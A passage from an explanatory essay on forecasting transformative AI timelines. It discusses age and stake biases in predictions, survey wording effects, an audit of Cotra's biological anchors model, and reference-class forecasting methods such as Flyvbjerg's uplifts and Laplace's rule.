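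Kelly's law is much weaker than what Maes reported, because Maes found predicted dates just before the end of a normal lifespan, while Kelly's law only requires them to fall before the forecaster's death. A thirty-year-old who expects AI in twenty years fits Kelly's law without any wishful thinking, and assuming a lifespan of 100 lets even more predictions fit. A useful test has to check whether the predicted date depends on the forecaster's age.

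Armstrong and Sotala tested the stronger version of the law on 55 predictions for which they could estimate when the predictor would die. Twelve of these (22%) fell within five years of that date in either direction. They took this as evidence against the law, although they didn't say how many to expect by chance. If the predicted dates were spread evenly over a fifty-year period that included the ten years around the predictor's death, 20% would fall in those ten years, so 22% is roughly what we should expect if the law is false.

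AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a second test, the correlation between a person's age and the wait they predicted for AI. If everyone expected to die at 80 and predicted that AI would arrive that year, a 35-year-old would predict a wait of 45 years, a 65-year-old would predict 15, and the correlation would be −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, so age accounted for about 0.03% of the variation in predicted waits.

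This rules out the strong version of the law as a general pattern, but not a weaker one. The cleaned dataset has only about 65 predictions, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.26 to +0.23, and older people could have a modest tendency to predict shorter waits. Two opposite effects might also cancel out, for example if some older people hope to see AI while others have become cautious after earlier disappointments. A few predictions for the distant future could also hide a pattern among the rest.

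A near-zero correlation is not evidence against wishful thinking shared by people of every age, because the correlation would be the same if everyone's predicted date were twenty years too early. To look for this kind of bias, AI Impacts suggests checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. Finding such a pattern would not prove bias, since someone who thinks AI is easy to build may for the same reason think it is easy to control.

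Maes may still have been right about mind uploading. The supposed motive for the bias is the wish to avoid death, and AI Impacts points out that uploading might save a person's life fairly directly, while human-level AI would not.

### Groups with different stakes

If people's stakes in AI affect the dates they predict, people with different stakes should predict different dates. AI Impacts checked this after cleaning the data, as described in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. It removed duplicates, survey summaries and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and added some predictions that the original dataset had missed, which left 65. It also used a different coding rule, recording the first year in which each statement implied that human-level AI was more likely than not. The medians below are for predictions made since 2000 and come from AI Impacts' *Group Differences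 in AI Predictions*. The percentages come from Armstrong's own re-count, which covers a larger set of predictions and which Grace published with the correction.

| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median date | 10–25 years away | Over 75 years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
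| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

People working on AGI expected it 18 years earlier than other AI researchers did. This could be because they wanted their life's work to succeed soon, because they knew more about the subject, or because people who already expected AGI soon were more likely to choose the field. AI Impacts mentions the last two explanations. We can't tell from the data which is responsible, and the groups are very small.

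Comparing survey answers with public statements from similar people helps test for selection bias. People choose whether to make public predictions, and those who do may have something exciting to say, while surveys also reach people who would otherwise have kept quiet. AI Impacts made this comparison for seven surveys. About half gave later dates than the public statements, the rest gave roughly the same dates, and AI Impacts put the overall difference at around a decade. For example, the median in a survey at a 2009 AGI conference was 2040, compared with 2033 for AGI researchers' public statements. Someone who knows the field only from articles and podcasts has therefore probably heard dates somewhat earlier than is typical of the field.

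Stakes and inside knowledge both look less important in much larger surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Neither years in the field nor citation count had a significant effect on when respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task, although each comparison used only a couple of hundred people. However, those who took their first degree in Asia expected the milestone 11 years earlier than everyone else. Financial interests or private evidence seem unlikely to explain this difference, so a gap between two groups is not enough to show that either one caused it.

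The newest comparison also finds little difference. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May 2026 of AI experts and of superforecasters, who are people selected for top accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. The question was when most of the panel would agree that a commercial AI system could outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Both groups gave a median 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming that it did, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. (These are not even-odds dates. An 80% chance of arrival and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does come make roughly a 40% chance by 2050.)

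Many of the experts have built careers on AI, and most superforecasters presumably have less at stake, but the two groups' forecast dates were three years apart. This counts against the idea that a career in AI shifts people's forecasts by decades. The similarity doesn't show that either group is right, because both follow the same news and may be influenced by each other's published forecasts.

### Has the field always overpromised?

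People often argue that transformative AI is far off because AI researchers have always promised human-level AI within twenty years and always been wrong. In 2016 Luke Muehlhauser investigated this claim for the Open Philanthropy Project by reading histories of the field and tracking down the original predictions.

The argument is partly right about the years from 1956 to 1973. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would reach and then surpass human intelligence around 1978. By 1970 his date was about 1994, so in eight years the expected wait had grown from 16 years to 24. AI Impacts' data also suggest unusual optimism in this period. All six predictions made before 1980 gave a wait shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an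 even chance of doing so, the probability of all six would be (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%.

Some of the most famous examples are unreliable, though. In 1970 Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine that Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, expected a machine with average human intelligence in "from three to eight years". Minsky vehemently denied saying this, and the article also contains a careless error, giving Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald". Simon did write in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. But in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face, so it is unclear whether the prediction was about human-level AI.

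Other researchers were less optimistic. Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists answered a 1972 survey about when computers would show adult human intelligence. Only 27% said within 20 years, while 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% correctly said more than 50 years.

Few people promised human-level AI after about 1973, so there were few such promises to break. The boom of the early 1980s centered mostly on expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. The MIRI collection contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. In 1977 John McCarthy, a founder of the field, thought it would take "five to 500 years". AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" at a 1984 panel to warn colleagues against raising expectations too high.

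So several of the field's most prominent members overpromised for about fifteen years, and people have quoted them ever since, but the field as a whole has not always overpromised. Muehlhauser also found that the collected predictions come from a narrow set of people. Of the 65 in the cleaned dataset, 5 are from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Most early AI papers predicted no date, and sceptics may have had less reason to publish one, so the surviving record probably makes the early field look more optimistic than it was.

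There were good reasons for doubt even at the peak. Muehlhauser thinks that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 critique of AI was largely correct, and notes that AI researchers hardly responded to it and often misrepresented it when they did. That could be motivated reasoning, since they had reason to want Dreyfus to be wrong. But Dreyfus was also an outsider with an abrasive style, so researchers with no stake in the answer might have ignored the critique too.

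This history is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but we can't use it to work out how far to move them. Someone who adds twenty years to a current forecast because of it is correcting today's forecasters for errors that a few other people made sixty years ago, when the evidence was very different.

### How the wording moves the date

Grace and colleagues' surveys provide a cleaner test than any collection of old predictions, because each respondent saw a randomly chosen version of a question. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents and the 2023 survey had 2,778. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which is achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

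Half of the respondents got fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take for the milestone to become that likely. The other half got fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and estimated the probability of reaching the milestone by each. In principle the two versions measure the same beliefs, but in 2023 the 50% date was 17 years away for people who got fixed probabilities and 34 years away for people who got fixed years. Fixed years had also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

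Since the assignment was random, the two halves should have contained the same mix of optimists, shareholders and worried safety researchers. The wording alone moved the date by 17 years, almost as much as the 18-year gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers. Anchoring may partly explain the difference, since mentioning "50 years" in a question makes that seem like a reasonable wait, but the surveys do not show the cause.

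The gap between tasks and jobs was even larger. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every job, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. Jobs are made up of tasks, so the date for all jobs should be no later than the date for all tasks. But the 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance of reaching the task milestone by 2047 and the job milestone by 2116. In 2022 the dates were 2060 and 2164.

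Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents gave later dates for occupations than for tasks, and the gap may not be purely due to wording. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well give a later date. Respondents also estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they joined it. Extending that progress at a constant rate gave a median of 19 more years, much closer to the answer for tasks.

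The surveys can still show changes over time if their wording stays the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the even-odds date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier. Even the fixed-years version's estimate of 34 years was shorter than the 2022 estimate of 37 years from both versions combined. But the dates are now mainly of historical interest, because they predate three years of rapid progress. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the surveys' methods, Grace ran a fourth round in 2024, and its results were still to come in October 2025.

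These effects make it risky to infer a motive from two people's dates. If one interviewer asks an executive when AGI will become more likely than not, and another asks a professor how likely it is within 20 years, the executive may well sound more optimistic even if their beliefs are identical. A forecaster can guard against this by answering both kinds of question before publishing. If the fixed-probability answer is 2035 and the fixed-year answers imply 2050, the forecaster does not yet have a settled view, and the 80% interval should be wide enough to reflect that.

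## Finding the judgement calls inside a timeline model

Old predictions can show how forecasters err as a group, but anyone relying on a single forecast needs to know where it could have gone wrong. If the forecaster has published a model, a reader can look through it for the places where the forecaster had to guess. A good one to practise on is the biological anchors report, which Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy circulated as a draft in 2020. It was probably the most influential AI timeline of the early 2020s, and Cotra was unusually open about her guesses. A prominent critic has since accused Open Philanthropy of arriving at its timelines for social reasons.

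### How the model produces a date

Cotra set a demanding threshold. She explained in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview about the draft, that she would count AI as transformative if it made the world economy grow about ten times faster, from 2–3% a year now to 20–30%.

The model compares the amount of computing needed to train transformative AI with the most that any developer could afford. It measures both in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that a computer carries out. The forecast date is the year when the affordable amount overtakes the amount needed.

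Nobody knew how much computing it would take to train transformative AI, so Cotra drew six guesses, or anchors, from biology. The lowest starts from the computation that a human brain performs while growing up, and comes to about 10²⁸ FLOP. The highest assumes that developers must match the computation of every animal brain in evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Another uses the size of the human genome. The remaining three assume a neural network on the scale of the brain, and differ in the length of the tasks it must learn, from seconds to years. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, Cotra spread 90% of her probability over the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

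The amount of training compute companies can afford grows because they spend more on training, chips get cheaper, and better algorithms get the same result from less computing. Multiplying these three growth factors gives the growth of effective compute. GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Starting from there, the model's median forecast for transformative AI was the early 2050s.

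Cotra's version left out the help AI might give to AI research before it became transformative. Tom Davidson added it in a 2023 revision and explained some of the broader lessons in a post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. As AI automates more tasks, it speeds up work on chips and algorithms, so the next tasks can be automated sooner. In the abstract Open Philanthropy published, Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do every cognitive task needs 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do 20% of them. The revision moved the median for AGI from 2053 to 2043.

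### A growth rate three times too low

Scott Alexander returned to the report in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He thought Cotra had been right about most of the hard questions, including that computing power would drive progress and that companies would invest heavily in data centres, but her date looked about twenty years too late. He attributed the error to the assumed growth rate of effective compute. By his account, Cotra and Davidson had assumed growth of 3.6 times a year, whereas the research group Epoch AI measured 10.7 times.

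A simplified sum shows how much this matters. Alexander describes the distance to AGI as twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of 10¹², which would take effective compute from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP to 10³⁵. If it grows by a factor *g* each year, the crossing takes 12 ÷ log₁₀(*g*) years. At 3.6 times a year that is 12 ÷ 0.556, or 21.6 years. At 10.7 times it is 12 ÷ 1.029, or 11.7 years. Starting in 2020, we arrive in about 2042 or 2032. (The full model gives a later date than 2042 partly because spending can't outgrow the world economy forever.)

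Alexander may have used the figure of 3.6 by mistake, because he also gives it as Epoch's measurement of the growth in physical computing alone, excluding algorithmic progress. His comparison draws on *Takeoff speeds update* (Crox 2025), which reruns Davidson's model with newer data. It gives the assumed growth as about 2.5 times a year and the measured growth as 12. The crossing takes 30 years at the assumed rate and 11 at the measured one. The assumed growth was far too slow with either set of figures, and the 30-year crossing matches Cotra's median almost exactly.

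The date itself could still be right, because the milestone has not arrived. The forecaster Matthew Barnett, whose median for Cotra's tenfold acceleration was around 2045 in December 2025, argued that 2050 was still reasonable for such a strict threshold. But the growth rate was an input that people could check, and it turned out to be wrong.

### The number Cotra adjusted by hand

Most of the shortfall was in algorithmic progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra assumed a rate of about 30% a year, but the measured rate was 200%, so the same result took a third as much computing each year.

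Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. She relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who had rebuilt six image-recognition systems dating from 2012 to 2019. The newest needed about 44 times less computation than the oldest to reach the same accuracy, so the computation required had halved roughly every 16 months. A 2013 study by Katja Grace, which Cotra knew through a colleague's summary, suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months across six other fields.

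She then lengthened the halving times. A reader who copied out her final values in the discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* lists halving times of two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. This slowed progress and made the date later. Cotra gave three reasons:

- The studies covered narrow problems with clear benchmarks, which large groups of researchers could optimise directly.
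- Nobody had trained a transformative model, so progress towards one could come only as a by-product of work on other systems.
- Such a model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

These are sensible reasons, and Cotra said there was "massive room for judgment" in how far to adjust, and that some readers would adjust the other way. There was a case for doing so. Hernandez and Brown had also found faster progress for some newer systems, including transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, as a commenter pointed out on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra's August 2022 revision. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy task by 2019, when most of the big improvements had already been made.

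Cotra also limited how much algorithms could ever improve, to a hundredfold for the lowest anchors and a hundred-thousandfold for the highest. At a measured threefold gain each year, AI developers would reach the hundredfold limit in just over four years. Correcting the halving time without lifting the limit would therefore leave much of the error in place.

### Auditing the model

An auditor starts by listing the model's discretionary choices, meaning the inputs and omissions where a competent person could have chosen differently. The auditor then marks whether each choice made the forecast date earlier or later than the obvious alternative would have.

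| Choice in the 2020 report | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Slowing algorithmic progress below the rate in the main source | Later |
| Limiting total gains from algorithms | Later |
| Leaving out the growing length of training runs | Later |
| Leaving out AI's help with AI research | Later |
| Assuming that 2020 algorithms were far less efficient than the brain | Later |
| Giving weight to the computation of all animal evolution | Later |
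| Giving weight to a single human childhood | Earlier |
| Expecting training runs costing $1 billion by 2025 | Earlier |
| Leaving out wars, regulation and other disruptions | Earlier |

Some judgement calls are hard to spot because they look like measurements. Cotra estimated that 2020 algorithms were 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, give or take one. She based this partly on comparisons of other human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In a comment highlighted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph noticed that most of these comparisons had little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020. They would have given a similar answer twenty years earlier or later. At a growth rate of 3.6 times a year, those 2.5 orders of magnitude account for four and a half years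 of the forecast.

Six choices in the table push the date later and three push it earlier. That imbalance is a reason to examine the choices more closely, but it proves little, because one choice with a large effect can outweigh five with small effects and another auditor might split the list differently.

The next step is to replace single values with ranges. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the evaluation group Apollo Research, criticised the report for treating the rates of chip and algorithm improvement as fixed numbers, which made the forecast overconfident. Alexander says the forecast gave less than a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by the date many people now give as their median.

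To see how wide the range should be, suppose we keep the total of 3.6 and the 30% for algorithms, so everything else contributes growth of about 2.8 times a year. With the halving times of 13 to 36 months from Cotra's sources, the crossing takes 17 to 22 years. With the measured halving time of about seven and a half months, it takes 13 years. The measured time falls outside the published range because that evidence was about other tasks. Halving the shortest published time and doubling the longest gives a range of six and a half months to six years, which would have included the measured time. The crossing then takes 12 to 24 years.

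The last step is to change one choice at a time and see how far the date moves. The table shows this for the growth rates in the simplified sum.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years to cross 10¹² |
|---|---|---|
| Growth that Alexander attributes to Cotra | 3.6× | 21.6 |
| Same, but algorithms halve the requirement every 16 months | 4.7× | 18.0 |
| Same, but algorithms improve at the measured rate | 8.3× | 13.1 |
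| Same, but physical computing grows at the measured rate | 4.7× | 17.9 |
| Both at the measured rates | 10.7× | 11.7 |

Algorithmic progress affects the result more than any other growth rate. Correcting it alone shortens the timeline by eight and a half years, compared with under four for physical computing. The order is the same if we start from Crox's 2.5. In the second row, undoing Cotra's adjustment accounts for about three and a half years, and the other five come from her weak evidence, a study of old image classifiers. Relying on that study was the larger mistake, and even a forecaster with no wish to be respectable could have made it.

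Alexander seems to oversimplify in concluding that one badly estimated parameter ruined the forecast and that the choice of anchors hardly mattered. When Crox reran Davidson's model, the compute requirement mattered at least as much as the growth rates. The original run reached full automation of the economy around 2040. Updating only the growth rates moved that date to late 2034. Updating only the compute requirement, on the assumption that AI from 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, moved it to 2032. Updating both moved it to late 2028. Crox admits that the update to the compute requirement was the more debatable of the two.

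The choices also interact. Each additional order of magnitude in the requirement adds 1.8 years to the forecast if growth is 3.6 times a year, but only about one year if growth is 10.7 times a year. The same change of anchor therefore shifts the forecast by almost twice as many years under the slower growth rate. An auditor who has found the two or three most important choices should also change them together.

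### The charge that the date was respectable

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI co-founder who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, attacked Cotra's 2020 report in 2021. One of his arguments was Platt's law, a joke that every forecast puts human-level AI thirty years away. Cotra's report had put it 32 years away. Alexander's 2022 review, excerpted in Scene Wiki's *Bio Anchors*, considered whether forecasters were fudging their numbers to get about thirty years, but left the question open.

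In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 2025), Yudkowsky turned this into a charge against Open Philanthropy, saying that it had reached its timelines by invalid reasoning, promoted them at the expense of better ones and let them control its funding. He called the staff "very earnest people" and didn't accuse them of lying. He said they had failed at the hard problem of keeping their beliefs about timelines from being influenced by what pleased funders and friends. This is a charge of motivated reasoning in Kunda's sense. It would matter if true, because Open Philanthropy probably held most of the money in AI safety, as Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* observed in 2022.

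Yudkowsky asked for evidence that people with shorter timelines had controlled substantial funding, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. He would count only evidence from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, since short timelines became much easier to admit to afterwards.

One reply concerned Davidson's 2023 revision, which came out two months after ChatGPT. An engineer who had worked on the model said in the discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that Davidson had the basic argument in a spreadsheet by December 2021, and that the report was essentially finished well before ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* confirms that people outside Open Philanthropy coded the model, so the funder isn't the only source for its early history. This is good evidence that Open Philanthropy worked on short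 timelines before they became fashionable. It is weaker evidence that the organisation would promote them, because the report was published after ChatGPT's release and its median of 2043 was still twenty years away.

Other replies were about grants. One commenter believed that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to work that assumed shorter timelines and higher risk than its supposed official view. Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw the AI work, had already written in 2016 that a more than 10% chance of transformative AI before 2036 was an important reason for making AI such a high priority. In reply to Yudkowsky, he said he had spent significant time between 2016 and 2022 considering what the organisation should do if it had ten, five or three years left. He also argued that a funder can make good decisions with mediocre forecasts, much as a trader can hedge a position without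 predicting every possible future price.

This sort of hedging did not persuade Yudkowsky. He compared it to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship who concedes a 10% chance that it will sink within a week while someone else is trying to get passengers into the lifeboats. He also thought that grants made "just in case" tended to fund papers that did more harm than good.

If the replies are accurate, the 2050s date did not control the grants, but social pressure could still have helped to produce the date, which is the other half of the charge. Defenders also can't dismiss the report as one researcher's opinion, because in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* Karnofsky had called it the biggest input into his timelines that didn't rest on trusting other people.

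### Separating motive from honest error

Social pressure could have pushed Cotra's forecast earlier or later, depending on whose respect she wanted. The philosopher William MacAskill recalled that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than her report forecast. Toby Ord surveyed eight people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2017, and their median dates for AGI ranged from 2024 to 2079, with 2034 in the middle. If Cotra had wanted to please colleagues like these, she would have chosen an earlier date. The gap between private and published views fits a wish to look sober to academics and officials, which would have led her to choose a later one. But the gap also fits a fear of encouraging others to race for AI. A commenter remembered a confidential talk in 2018 at which people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but kept quiet for that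 reason.

Cotra's behaviour gives some support to the view that her error was honest. In August 2022 she moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040, three months before ChatGPT made such dates easier to defend. She had also told readers which number she trusted least, and that number turned out to be badly wrong. Someone reasoning towards a preferred conclusion, even unconsciously, would have had less reason to point out the weakest part of the argument.

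The model was flexible enough to produce almost any date. Daniel Kokotajlo, who called the report the best thing anyone had written on timelines, replaced each input in the same spreadsheet with a value he thought more accurate and got a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky replied that if the method can give 2030 as easily as 2050, people are choosing the parameters to fit their intuitions. Kokotajlo thought that playing with the model had changed his intuitions, not that his intuitions had determined his inputs, but said it was hard to be sure.

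Earlier versions of the spreadsheet would help to settle whether Cotra chose the halving times to get a respectable answer. She could not have done so if she fixed them before she saw what date they produced. If she first got 2038 and then slowed algorithmic progress, the suspicion would be much stronger, even if she gave the same three reasons.

A blind test could also help. Researchers could give forecasters the evidence Cotra had in 2020 and ask each for a halving time, telling only half of them what date their answer implied. If those who weren't told the date lengthened the halving time as much as she did, her adjustment was probably an ordinary reading of the evidence. If only those who were told the date lengthened it, the wish for a respectable answer would be a better explanation. The test would need people who don't know how fast algorithms have improved since 2020, and such people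 are now hard to find among AI forecasters.

Forecasters can make the question easier to answer next time by recording their inputs before they run the model. Those who can't publish their inputs yet can publish a hash of them, as one commenter suggested for beliefs that people have to keep private. A hash is a short code computed from a document. It doesn't reveal the contents, but once the forecaster releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the inputs haven't changed.

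## Making a reference-class forecast

Recording inputs in advance can show that a forecaster didn't choose them to reach a particular date, but it can't make them accurate. To improve accuracy, a forecaster can try the outside view, which bases estimates on how similar projects turned out. This is easiest for projects such as books and railways, because many have been completed, and harder for AGI, which nobody has built yet.

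### Moving a guess towards the average

Asking how long similar projects took was part of a more general procedure for correcting experts' predictions, which Kahneman and Tversky wrote up in 1977 and published in 1979. It has five steps:

1. Choose a reference class of similar cases.
2. Find or estimate the average outcome in that class and how widely the outcomes vary.
3. Make an intuitive estimate for the present case from its particulars.
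4. Estimate how well intuitive estimates of this kind predict outcomes.
5. Move the intuitive estimate towards the class average, going further if such estimates predict badly.

The last step uses a formula:

estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. The forecaster keeps the intuitive estimate if predictions are perfect (ρ = 1) and should give the class average every time if they are worthless (ρ = 0).

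Kahneman and Tversky's example is a publisher who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when similar books average 4,000. Few publishers know their ρ, the correlation between their predictions and actual sales, so an analyst can ask how often they could correctly say which of two manuscripts would sell more. Doubling that proportion and subtracting one gives a rough value for ρ. A publisher who would be right 80% of the time has a ρ of about 0.6, so the corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

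Forecasters need the correction because people match their predictions to their impressions. An editor who prefers a manuscript to 95% of its competitors tends to predict sales in the top 5%, although a good impression is only loosely related to sales. Kahneman and Tversky agreed that forecasters who make the correction will almost never predict an exceptional outcome, and that an expert might object to this. They replied that a fallible forecaster can identify a few exceptional cases only by wrongly calling many others exceptional.

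We can try the formula on Kahneman's textbook team, whose members guessed they would need about two years when similar teams had taken seven to ten. If we use seven years as the class average and assume a ρ of 0.4 for illustration, the corrected estimate is 7 + 0.4 × (2 − 7) = 5 years. This is closer than the team's guess, but still three years short of the eight the book took. Using the middle of the range, 8.5 years, as the class average raises the estimate only to 5.9.

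The formula does not apply here because it assumes a guess that matches the forecaster's impression, which this one didn't. To check for a match, Kahneman and Tversky suggest asking the expert what share of the class made a stronger impression than the present case, and what share had a better outcome than the one predicted. If the two shares are about equal, the formula applies. Fox, the team's curriculum expert, had rated the team slightly below average, so more than half of the other teams must have impressed him more, yet none of them had finished in under two years. A guess that matched his impression would have been a little longer than average, perhaps nine years, and the formula would then have given 8.5 + 0.4 × (9 − 8.5) = 8.7 years.

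The estimate of 8.7 years assumes that the team would finish the book. About 40% of the similar teams never finished, so a full forecast would also have included a roughly 40% chance that this team never would.

Forecasters also need to correct their ranges, which are usually too narrow. Kahneman and Tversky cite a review of studies in which people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer. The answer typically fell outside the range more than 25% of the time, instead of the expected 2%. Weather forecasters were an exception, probably because they face similar situations repeatedly and soon learn what happened. Other forecasters can start with the range for the whole class and multiply its width by √(1 − ρ²). If ρ is 0.4, the multiplier is 0.92, so the particulars of the case should narrow the range by only 8%.

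Kahneman and Tversky had tried the procedure enough to think it feasible, but they warned that nobody had evaluated it systematically.

### Adding 57% to the cost of a tram line

Governments later adopted a simpler version for large building projects. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes the first practical use, which he helped design for the UK Department for Transport. The planner first chooses a class of past projects that is broad enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough to be comparable to the new project. The planner then works out the distribution of outcomes in that class, and finally bases the forecast on where the new project falls in that distribution.

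The outcome is the cost overrun, as a percentage of the budget at the time of the decision to build. Flyvbjerg used the distribution of overruns to calculate an "uplift", the percentage to add to a new budget to have a given chance of staying within it.

| Type of project | Average overrun | Uplift for a 50% chance | Uplift for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 44.7% | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33.8% | 23% | 55% |
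| Roads | 20.4% | 15% | 32% |

A planner who draws up a conventional budget in effect predicts an overrun of zero. Flyvbjerg's method gives that prediction no weight, which is the same as setting ρ to 0. Planners may use a smaller uplift only if they have evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than the people who planned the earlier projects.

The first recorded use of reference-class forecasting was in October 2004, when the engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed the plans for Edinburgh's Tram Line 2 for a committee of the Scottish Parliament. The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, making about £320 million. Arup thought the promoter had prepared this figure rigorously. But under the rail uplifts, the project needed a budget of £357 million (£255 million × 1.40) for an even chance of staying within it, and £400 million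 (£255 million × 1.57) for an 80% chance. Arup added that even these figures were probably too low, because the line was at an earlier stage of planning than the projects used to calculate the uplifts.

Flyvbjerg published the case before there was a final cost, so it shows how the method works but not whether the £400 million estimate was right. The evidence that conventional forecasts are biased is much stronger. Cost forecasts had not become more accurate over the 70 years for which he had data.

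Flyvbjerg relies on psychology experiments for evidence that an outside view improves forecasts. In one, new college students expected on average to outperform 84% of the other students in their subject. Researchers asked a second group about their own and their peers' entrance scores before asking for a prediction. Both groups already knew these scores, but the second group's average prediction was 20% lower. The second group was still overconfident.

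### When the planner wants a wrong answer

Flyvbjerg offers two explanations for the overruns. One is optimism bias, which he calls self-deception. The other is strategic misrepresentation, in which planners deliberately understate costs and overstate benefits to win funding for their project. Cities compete fiercely for national rail money, and a city that published honest figures would lose to rivals that did not. Flyvbjerg rules out poor data and crude models as the cause because errors in both directions would then have roughly cancelled out, and forecasts would have improved as the data did, but neither happened.

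The same uplift can correct both honest mistakes and deliberate distortion, because the calculation does not depend on why earlier planners were wrong. But dishonest planners have reason to resist the more accurate forecast that honest ones should welcome, so Flyvbjerg wants independent bodies to review forecasts and governments to halt projects whose figures look inflated. He would even consider criminal penalties for people who consistently mislead. From August 2004, British local authorities had to include the uplifts when they applied for national transport funding.

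A compulsory uplift can also cause problems. Flyvbjerg notes that builders may spend a larger reserve simply because it is there. A promoter who knows that officials will add 57% could also submit a lower estimate, and past overruns would then be a poor guide to future ones.

An uplift could also correct some of an AI company's announcements. If the company has published dozens of launch dates, an investor can compare them with the actual launches and work out how much time to add to the next one. The same would work for a data centre's opening date. It does not work for an executive's prediction of AGI, because no company has delivered AGI, so there are no actual dates to compare with the predicted ones.

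The method generally needs many finished cases that resemble the present one, with records that include the failures. Flyvbjerg had 172 completed projects for roads alone. Two limitations he accepts apply to forecasts of AGI: a suitable class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies, and an outside view can miss outcomes more extreme than anything in the past.

### Laplace's rule

When there are no finished cases, a forecaster can still use how long people have tried and failed. The obvious calculation divides successes by attempts. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that this gives AGI zero probability of arriving next year, and would have given the same answer for every past invention until the year it appeared.

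The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had a better rule. He asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen on each of the last *N* days. His answer was (*N* + 1) ÷ (*N* + 2), the success rate we get by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. By the same rule, something that has failed *n* times and never succeeded has a 1 ÷ (*n* + 2) chance of succeeding on the next attempt.

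Davidson first applies this to AGI by treating each year since 1956 as one trial. By 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of success in the next year was 1 in 66. The chance of failing for sixteen years in a row was 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. Everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator, which leaves 65/81. The chance of AGI by 2036 was 16/81, or 19.8%. If we repeat the calculation from 2026, with 70 failures and ten years to go, we get 10/81, or 12.3%.

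Applying the rule at the start, in 1956, shows the problem with these figures. It would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and 91% within ten, but ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that quickly. Treating each month as a trial raises the ten-year figure to 99%.

The length of a trial stops mattering after enough failures. With monthly trials, the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 is 20.0%, almost the same as with yearly ones. But the rule is still too optimistic, because the only evidence it uses against AGI coming soon is that AGI has not come yet. Davidson compares this to seeing a building that has stood for a month and concluding that it will probably stand for about another month, when we already know that most buildings last much longer. Similarly, even before anyone had failed to build AGI, people in 1956 had reason to expect that it would be hard.

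### Davidson's four inputs

In statistics, a prior is what someone believes before taking a particular body of evidence into account. Laplace's is called uninformative because it assumes almost nothing. Davidson's is semi-informative because it adds some common sense and some history, but no evidence about how good AI is. It needs four inputs:

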